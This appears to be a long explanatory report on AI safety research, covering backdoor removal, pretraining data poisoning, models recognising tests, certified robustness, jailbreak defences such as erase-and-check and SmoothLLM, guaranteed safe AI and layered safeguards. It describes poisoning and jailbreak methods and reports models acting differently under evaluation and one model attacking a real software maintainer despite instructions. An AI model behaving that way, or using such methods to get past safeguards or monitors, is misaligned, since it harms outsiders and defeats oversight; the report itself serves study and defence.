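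The team planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training produces them. It tests whether standard methods would remove such behaviour if a model had it. The result applies only to the methods tested, and a different form of adversarial training has done better.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) started with five models that other researchers had backdoored, each to give harmful answers when a prompt contained a particular keyword. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers, with and without perturbations to the models' hidden states, and without using the keywords. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

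With its trigger present, one model scored −6.95 before this training, −1.27 after ordinary preference training and 2.78 after latent adversarial training. In the least successful case, the corresponding scores were −4.59, −4.34 and 0.00. Ordinary training made the backdoor stronger in another model, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Latent adversarial training improved the scores of all five models, and reduced accuracy on a general knowledge test by less than one percentage point compared with ordinary training.

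Sheshadri and colleagues overstate their results when they suggest that their method solves the sleeper agent problem. They didn't know the triggers, but they knew roughly what the hidden behaviour was and used a collection of harmful text to push the models towards it. A developer who doesn't suspect any particular behaviour wouldn't know what text to use. The hidden behaviour might be a subtle flaw in otherwise good code, which openly harmful answers may not resemble. All the models also had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the method may not work on larger models if backdoors are harder to remove from them.

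### Planting a backdoor through public text

Developers collect much of their pre-training data from the public web, so outsiders can try to plant backdoors by publishing text there. This is a form of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, so poisoning seemed to become less practical as models grew.

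Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

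Gibberish is only a nuisance, and the result doesn't show that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour. The team also poisoned fine-tuning data so that a model answered harmful requests when a trigger was present, and found that the absolute number of poisoned examples mattered most. In another experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, though the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

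More recent work makes it harder to rely on later training to undo the damage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, then turned the models into agents using only clean data, including examples of safe behaviour. With one kind of trigger, which can occur in ordinary use, the finished agent with 4 billion parameters ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for the one with 0.6 billion. With a second trigger, a rare string of characters, it was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

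The poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks and almost never ran the command without a trigger, so normal testing would not have revealed the problem. The clean training did not include adversarial training against the backdoor. The models are tiny by current standards, and the increase with size is based on only three sizes, though it is in the same direction as in *Sleeper Agents*.

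### Models that recognise tests

A model might also behave differently in tests even if nobody planted a trigger. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented companies or suspiciously convenient chances to cheat. A model could learn to behave well whenever it recognises a test, while pursuing other aims in real use. Adversarial training would then keep correcting its behaviour in situations it recognised as tests. Researchers have shown only that current models can often recognise tests, an ability called evaluation awareness, and that doing so can change how they behave.

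In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions such as withholding or distorting information. eWeek's *AI Might 'Scheme' Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research* reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

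These are reductions of about thirtyfold. But the models often recognised in their reasoning that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition lowered the rate of covert actions, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure...* Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in situations that don't look like tests, though we can't tell how much from the published rates alone.

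Models recognise tests well, though far from perfectly. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three proprietary families did best. These scores come from asking models directly, and models may notice less while working on a task.

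Counting how often models mention being tested has the opposite weakness, since a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the hidden states of six open-weight models distinguished test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign that the model had detected a test. The internal signal barely predicted which answers would mention a test, so its role in the models' behaviour is unclear. But when the team shifted the hidden states of several models in the direction associated with tests, the models mentioned being tested more often.

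Safety training could make this problem worse by rewarding good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5's mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. This is concerning because *Sleeper Agents* also found that training improved a model's ability to tell one situation from another. But the rise in mentions doesn't show that Claude was hiding worse behaviour. Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to judge one leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

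The UK AI Security Institute has tried to address this problem with more realistic tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They copied the tools of a real coding assistant so closely that models could hardly tell simulated ordinary tasks from the institute's own records of real work. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work, often because the stakes were unusually high. Better simulation can't easily remove that clue, because the situations that matter most are rare in real use.

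The team found no confirmed sabotage. They acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or only after some trigger they didn't try, which is a practical version of the RSA-2048 problem.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. In July 2026, during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into software maintained by a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. It had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, recreated the situation in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked separately it usually said that an attack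 would harm a real person. It still continued in 3 of 25 runs after the team added an explicit instruction not to attack.

The team calls this motivated reasoning, because the model's faulty arguments always favoured the conclusion that let it continue its task. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, since the team had little information about how Anthropic trained the model. The behaviour itself is well documented. Mythos 5 attacked during testing, and its belief that the target was simulated made the attack seem acceptable. This differs from the feared strategy in which a model waits to misbehave until nobody is watching.

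Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same general kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. The team can't confidently credit this improvement to better alignment, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

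Recognising a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted delivery in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. It might be more careful on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated, and one of them was a real person. For this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has concluded that it is in a simulation.

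## Proofs of robustness and how far they reach

A model that recognises tests can pass them all and still misbehave in use. A proof of robustness doesn't have this weakness, because it covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried. Researchers can already produce such proofs for image classifiers and for a few kinds of attack on language models, but the proofs cover only a small part of what an attacker can do.

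### Tracking every permitted change through a network

The most direct method is bound propagation. It replaces each input number with a range that includes every permitted change, then calculates ranges at each layer that are certain to contain every value the layer could produce from those inputs. If the correct label has the highest score everywhere in the final ranges, no permitted attack can change the network's answer.

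Suppose a small network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both equal to 1, and an attacker can change each by up to 0.3. One hidden unit computes $x_1-x_2$ and another computes $x_2-x_1$, with negative results replaced by zero. The network's score is 1.5 minus both outputs, and a positive score means the correct label. The inputs stay between 0.7 and 1.3, so neither unit can output more than 0.6. The score therefore can't fall below $1.5-0.6-0.6=0.3$, and the label is certified because the score is always positive.

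If the attacker can move each input by 0.5, each unit can output up to 1 and the lower bound on the score falls to −0.5, so the method gives no certificate. The network is still robust, because the two units can never both be above zero and the true lowest score is 0.5. The method loses this relationship by computing a separate range for each unit, and in a deep network the resulting imprecision adds up from layer to layer.

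*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) calls methods of this kind conservative because they sometimes fail to certify an input whose classification no attack can change. Exact methods always determine whether an attack can succeed, but as of 2019 none had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. A common compromise is to split the region and bound each part separately. In the example, one split is enough. In the half where $x_1$ is larger, the second unit outputs zero and the score is at least 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other half. But a large network may need many splits, and each one can double the number of cases.

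Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are even harder to verify. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) traces the difficulty to attention, the step that sets how much each token affects the processing of the others. Attention multiplies pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. For example, if two numbers lie between −1 and 1 and are always equal, their product is never negative, but a method that tracks only their ranges must allow for a product as low as −1.

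*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) carries bounds through the layers of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two small language models from 2019. It certifies how individual attention heads behave when the input changes within a limited neighbourhood, which is far from showing that a chatbot will refuse a request. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies techniques that companies use to spread large models over many processors. This makes larger calculations possible but doesn't by itself tighten loose bounds.

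### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues took a different route that doesn't require looking inside the network. They turn any classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ would most often give to noisy copies of the image:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise from a normal distribution, added independently to every pixel value, and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

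Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability at least $p_A$, and any other label with probability at most $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ keeps the same label under every change to the image whose length is less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

The length of a change, or its $\ell_2$ norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ gives the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion $p$ of the distribution below it. If $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are about 2.33 and −2.33, so $R\approx0.25\times4.65\approx1.16$.

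The proof works because an attacker who changes the image only moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so most of the votes can't change. With two labels, the worst case for the defender is a classifier whose mistakes all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the attack. The probability of the correct label after a change $\delta$ is then

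$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

In the example, this falls from 99% to 91% for a change of length 0.5, to 63% for length 1, and to 50% for length 1.16. The correct label keeps its majority for any change shorter than 1.16.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, so it applies to a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the formula without knowing more about $f$, because for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same probabilities would make $g$ output a different label.

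In practice, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so developers estimate it by running $f$ on many noisy copies of the image. If 1,000 copies all get the same label, then $p_A$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of about 1.23 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. With 10,000 unanimous copies, the radius rises only to 1.60. Running a chatbot on 10,000 of last term's messages is also sampling, but the noisy copies support a much stronger conclusion because the defender chooses the noise and the theorem limits how much an attacker can gain by changing the image. Nothing comparable limits how differently a chatbot may respond to a message that an attacker has designed.

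*LipNeXt* (2026) objects that existing smoothing methods typically allow a false certificate up to 0.1% of the time and need thousands or tens of thousands of model runs per image. The number of runs is the more serious problem for most uses, since it would make a popular service thousands of times more expensive to run.

### Certified accuracy on photographs

Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet made smoothing the first certified defence to give useful accuracy on large photographs. Each row of the table uses the amount of noise that worked best for that radius:

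| Radius | Images certified and correctly labelled (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 | 37 | 57 |
| 2 | 19 | 57 |
| 3 | 12 | 44 |

A change of length 1 can alter one pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. Small changes add up quickly when they cover the whole image. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels alters each value by only a third of a step. Even on a tiny CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps, the usual limit, makes a change of length 1.74, which is larger than the radius of 1.16 in the example.

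Later work raised certified accuracy mainly by removing noise from the noisy copies before classifying them. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes a version in which a diffusion model removes the noise, so that a standard classifier can do the voting. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that errors in the diffusion model's noise estimates slightly distort the images the classifier receives. It uses a form of adversarial training to make the classifier robust to these errors. This method set new records for certified accuracy on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits. The training makes the classifier's votes more consistent, and the smoothing theorem turns that consistency into a guarantee.

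*LipNeXt* avoids sampling by building networks whose outputs can't change faster than a fixed rate. The two-input linear classifier has this property too. After its adversarial training step, its score at (1, 1) is 2.24 and changes by at most 2.31 per unit of distance, so no point within 0.97 of (1, 1) has a different label. *LipNeXt* extends this approach to image networks with a billion parameters, and its guarantees are certain instead of 99.9% reliable.

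Size alone no longer prevents certification for images, but the definition of an allowed change still does. A slight rotation or a patch of artificial fog can change pixel values by a very large amount, and a certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover that.

### Certificates against added text

Smoothing doesn't transfer directly to language, because nobody can add a little normally distributed noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) gives this as its reason for randomly deleting parts of the user's message instead. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that limiting how fast a network's output can change also suits language poorly, because such limits measure distance between embeddings rather than texts, become more conservative with each layer, and stop attention from focusing sharply on one token.

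*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal et al., 2023) instead certifies a filter that checks prompts before they reach the chatbot. Many jailbreaks add a string of strange tokens to a forbidden request. The paper's procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a chosen maximum, and runs the filter on every version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

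Suppose a pupil asks for an essay on volcanoes and adds 12 tokens of gibberish. After 12 deletions, the filter checks the plain request. If the filter would flag that request on its own, the procedure is certain to block the longer prompt, whatever the 12 tokens are.

The certified detection rate is therefore the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests, so measuring it requires no attacks. It was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the team trained for the task and tested on 120 harmful requests. With up to 20 deletions, both versions passed at least 97% of harmless prompts.

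The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 100 tokens, these are the numbers of versions to check:

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Up to 6 tokens | Up to 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 7 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 586 | 1,811 |
| Scattered anywhere | 1.3 billion | about $7\times10^{20}$ |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, guarding against six adversarial tokens scattered through a prompt took 28 seconds for each one, even with the faster filter and short prompts. They knew of no attack that scattered its tokens this way, so the certificates that took less computation were suited to the types of attack known at the time.

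Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, protect the chatbot itself. They noticed that optimised strings are fragile, and that changing 10% of a string's characters at random could cut its success rate to below 1%. Their defence makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each, and collects the model's answers. If more than half the answers are harmful, it returns one of those. Otherwise it returns a safe one. When each altered copy defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the defence succeeds with probability

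$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

If $\alpha$ is 80%, using ten copies raises the defence's chance of success to 99.4%. If $\alpha$ is 40%, it lowers that chance to 37%, because each copy is more likely to fail than to succeed. The defence also needs ten answers from the model for every one it returns.

To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack always fails once $k$ or more characters of its string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two models with 7 billion parameters and found that it rarely holds. On Llama 2, the success rate of optimised strings fell smoothly as more characters changed, roughly following

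$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

The attack's success rate is 4.4% when six characters are changed and never falls below 1.3%. The two researchers therefore replace "always fails" with "fails at least 95% of the time" and calculate that changing six characters and using ten copies is enough for a 95% chance of stopping an attack.

Their certificate is less misleading than the original, but it loses much of the value of a proof. The 95% is based on measurements of existing attacks, so it might differ for a new one. They also assume that the attacker can't adapt the string to the altered copies. Finally, the 95% applies to a single attempt, and an attacker can make many.

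### Reworded requests

A pupil who wants an essay can also ask how a top student would answer the question. This prompt has no added string, so deleting tokens from it never recovers the plain request, and erase-and-check's guarantee doesn't apply. Changing a tenth of the characters doesn't help either, because the model can still read a question full of typing errors. Most of the altered copies may therefore succeed, and the majority vote would then let the attack through.

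*Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) describes both certificates as assuming that the attack is local. SmoothLLM needs the attack to depend on a string that a limited number of edits will break, and the basic form of erase-and-check needs the attack to be a block of limited length at the end of the prompt. When an attack has neither property, the certificate doesn't apply and adds nothing to the protection the model already had. The defences may still stop some reworded requests. Robey and colleagues report lower success rates for PAIR, an attack that writes fluent prompts, but this is a test result that the proof doesn't cover.

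The same limitation affects monitors that read a whole conversation. A standard statistical rule adds up each message's suspicion score and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. A theorem shows that, for a given rate of false alarms, no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change. But *Breaking the Assumptions* points out that this guarantee requires the total to drift down in harmless conversations and up once an attack begins. An attacker can prevent the rise by making every message look innocent.

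Some recent certificates come closer to covering changes in wording. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) certifies a language model's predictions against synonym replacement. It groups randomly altered versions of a text by meaning and discards those whose meaning has changed too much, which gives tighter guarantees than earlier methods with less computation. Synonym replacement is only a small part of rewording, though. It doesn't include putting a request into the past tense, translating it into Swahili or turning it into a story. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also offers a guarantee for a smoothing defence and reports success against adaptive attacks.

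To certify that a model will refuse a request however it is reworded, someone would first have to define the set of rewordings. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* explains that if the set is every text up to some length, a verifier that can only query the model may have to try them all. Verification becomes practical when rules describe the set compactly, as they can for dates or commands in a fixed format, but nobody has such rules for all the ways of asking for an essay.

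Proofs about a single prompt are difficult too. Kapoor and colleagues built their tree of continuations for model checking, a standard way of verifying systems that move between states, but the tree includes only the most likely next tokens at each step. If those tokens always cover 90% of the probability, the tree is guaranteed to cover only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, of the total probability after 20 tokens. Any continuation outside the tree could be harmful, so the method can establish a minimum probability of harm but not a maximum. The four models they studied had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters.

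### Guaranteed safe AI

All these certificates concern a model's inputs and outputs, but whether an answer does harm depends on what happens afterwards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending proofs to the consequences. Bengio is among the paper's 17 authors. A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including how uncertain those effects are.
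- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If a full proof isn't possible, it may instead produce an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

Suppose a school lets an AI system run its boilers. The world model could be a set of equations for how the classrooms warm and cool, with a margin of error for the weather and open windows. The specification could be that no classroom goes below 15 or above 28 degrees. The verifier would check each plan from the AI and reject any it couldn't prove safe. Nobody would need to understand how the AI made its plans. A deceptive system would gain nothing by recognising a test, because the verifier would also check every plan in real use.

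Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide this level of assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safeguards within a day. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with early bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. They think powerful AI should have to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations.

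An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. They reply first that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a plan that is provably safe for $n$ steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This makes the guarantee accurate but can also make it weak. A model with an error rate of 0.1% per step supports a guarantee of only 37% over 1,000 steps. A 99% guarantee over the same number of steps requires an error rate of about one in 100,000 per step.

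Their second reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. This is less convincing, because someone carrying out a plan can correct mistakes along the way and needs only one route to succeed, while a verifier has to predict that no route leads to harm.

They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. This is an advantage because others can then examine and challenge the assumptions.

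People are particularly hard to model, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a set of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. This could work well for the boilers, where the proof could cover any pattern of opening windows. It would work badly for a chatbot, because if the proof had to hold whatever a reader did with an explanation of locks, the only safe answer would be a refusal.

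It is hard to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because harm depends on context and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read its beliefs.

### The critics' case

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson accepts that formal proofs are useful, but argues that they apply to symbols and not to the world. For example, engineers used a formal tool to verify that the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software was free of certain internal faults. They didn't prove that the rover would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, which means that even perfect verification would leave about 80% of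 the risk in place.

Dickson thinks the threats that worry people most are far too complex to model. He argues that to prove a DNA sequence is harmless, a verifier would have to simulate its effects on a human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated* and adds that biologists don't know what a large share of human RNA does. Dickson says that even with a perfect simulation, developers would lack detailed enough measurements to start it from.

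Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a proof describes the system they are using. A user who receives a proof about a chatbot can't tell whether the company is running that same chatbot on its servers. Cryptography and inspections might help, but somebody would have to set them up.

Defenders of the approach reply that he has chosen the hardest version of each problem. In a response published with the essay, one reader points out that proponents want DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain listed pathogens, which doesn't require simulating a body. This is right, and it shows how much a proof's reach depends on the specification, since a list of known pathogens is easy to state precisely but doesn't cover new ones.

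Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers Dickson criticises, says in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that proofs are possible. His priority is infrastructure that AI attackers can't break, such as software without security holes. Another commenter agrees that a program can carry a proof that it will never run two motors in opposite directions, but asks how anyone would specify that a program never triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's database through a series of normal requests. Specification is the hard part of that example, even though it involves only software and doesn't require simulating biology.

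Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that such limits are fundamental. One of his results is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own behaviour are NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that solves every case. But engineers routinely solve many practical cases of such problems, so this result is a weaker objection than the difficulty of specifying what to check.

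Research on world models is also at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for the next generation of AI agents, based on learned models that people can formally analyse. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions alone don't make a world model safe to rely on. Errors can also enter through its observations, its memory or the way a planner uses it.

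### Cheap proofs and expensive specifications

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. Its original aims were to show that AI could run critical systems under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. Its methods and targets have since changed.

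In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected, so he no longer saw much value in paying a team to develop specialised AI for the work. In the programme's May 2026 plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that £18 million intended for that team went into tools for writing and checking proofs instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme ends in 2027.

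Security software is a sensible choice because its specifications are unusually clear and engineers have verified such software before. Ammann cites seL4, the verified core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks by a red team on real machines, including a helicopter. Such proofs used to take so much expert labour that few projects could produce them. But the change of direction means that the programme's main demonstrations will now cover the software around AI systems, or software that AI might attack, and not the behaviour of general-purpose AI itself.

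AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. Omohundro reported a forecast that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. By the end of that year, AI systems had far exceeded that level and were writing machine-checked proofs for problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof, because a small, carefully built program checks every step and rejects the proof if any is wrong. Dalrymple adds that this checking gives AI developers a training signal that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

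Ammann's most concrete proposal for neural networks is the neural certificate. To show that a controller keeps a power grid stable, an engineer can look for a quantity, similar to energy, that always falls until the grid settles. If such a quantity exists, the grid is stable. Finding one by hand is often infeasible, but a second neural network can learn a candidate, and checking it is much easier than finding it. The method suits controllers with a known physical system and a clear goal, but a chatbot has neither.

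Expert attackers have gotten forbidden help from every leading model they have seriously tried to break, so even a better prover could not prove that these models never give it. Developers would first have to build a model that never does, and adversarial training is still one of their main ways of trying. Even then, the proof would have to account for the effects of billions of learned numbers, and those effects may have no short explanation of the kind a mathematical proof needs.

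Dickson expected AI to help with proving but doubted it would help nearly as much with modelling and specification. Progress in 2026 fits that prediction so far, though AI might yet become good at drafting specifications for people to review. Ammann largely agrees about where the difficulty now lies. She writes that as proofs become automatic, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. Part of her programme is therefore about helping people write and check specifications, and about how those affected by a system should decide which risks are acceptable.

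Developers could avoid defining harm by using a classifier to identify harmful answers. Dalrymple and colleagues list specifications with learned components as an option, and existing certificates for chatbots depend on a filter or a judge. A proof could then establish that the chatbot never gives an answer the classifier labels as harmful. But the classifier would itself be a neural network trained on examples, and an attacker could look for harmful answers that it labels as safe.

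## Combining safeguards when none is sufficient

A classifier that sometimes labels harmful answers as safe can still be useful, because an attacker has to get a harmful answer out of the chatbot and then past the classifier. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth, which Bengio favours in the interim report because no single method guarantees safety. The January 2025 report compares the approach to infection control, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing work well together although none is fully effective alone. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* includes a diagram of the layers as slices of Swiss cheese, where every slice has holes but an attack succeeds only if it meets holes that line up.

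### What each safeguard adds

GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by a nonprofit that studies AI governance, maps five current practices. Developers filter the data for pre-training, train the model further afterwards, monitor its use, control who has access, and evaluate it before release. Adversarial training is part of the further training. Evaluations block no attacks themselves, but they help developers decide whether to release a model and which safeguards it needs. The others each stop some attacks that the rest are likely to miss:

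| Safeguard | What it can stop | What can still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the pre-training data | Requests for facts the model never learned, whatever the wording | Harm that needs only ordinary knowledge, or material the user supplies |
| Adversarial training | Disguised requests, and instructions hidden in material the model has to read | New kinds of attack |
| Input classifier | Recognisable attacks, before the model writes anything | Requests that look innocent |
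| Output classifier | Harmful answers, whatever prompt produced them | Answers in code, or whose harm isn't visible in the text |
| Account monitoring | Repeated attempts, and projects split across conversations | A single successful attempt, or a user with several accounts |
| Access limits | Requests from people without a legitimate need | Misuse by approved users |

Adversarial training is hardest to replace when the right response is something other than refusal. A classifier can only block the volcano page or its summary, while a well-trained chatbot can still finish the summary for the pupil. Access limits can supply the context about users that adversarial training lacks. For example, the school's supplier could let teachers, but not pupils, request model essays.

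People can also check a model's outputs. Bengio considers this essential for high-stakes decisions but points out that it is impractical for a chat service with millions of users.

### How much a second layer helps

Suppose refusal training misses 10% of attacks and an output classifier also misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the classifier misses a tenth of the attacks that get past the training, so 1% of all attacks succeed. But the same attacks may tend to defeat both. If the classifier misses half of those that get past the training, 5% succeed. In general,

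$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{training misses})\times P(\text{classifier misses}\mid\text{training misses})$$

Testing the classifier on its own doesn't show how often it misses the attacks that get past adversarial training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 attacks get past the training, and the classifier misses 50 of those and 50 of the 900 that the training stops. Each safeguard has a 10% miss rate, so multiplying the two rates gives a combined rate of 1%, but the actual combined rate is 5%. Depending on the overlap, it could be anywhere from zero to 10%, so developers have to test the safeguards together.

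The chatbot and the classifier probably share some weaknesses, because they are often similar language models whose developers trained them on similar attacks. For example, both may be weak in the same rare languages.

Attackers also do better if they can work on one layer at a time. Suppose one trick in 100 gets past the training and, independently, one in 100 gets past the classifier. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attack worked needs about 10,000 attempts on average. If error messages reveal which safeguard blocked each attempt, the attacker can look for the two tricks separately, which takes about 200 attempts, and then combine them. This assumes the tricks still work when combined, which they may not.

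### Anthropic's classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team starts with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what is allowed, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is forbidden, such as helping to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers in each category. The team translates, paraphrases and disguises these with known jailbreaks, and has a model write further attacks. They then fine-tune language models on the results to produce one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, so the classifiers also go through a kind of adversarial training. The output classifier updates its assessment after every token, so it can stop an answer partway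 through.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it far too strict for real use.

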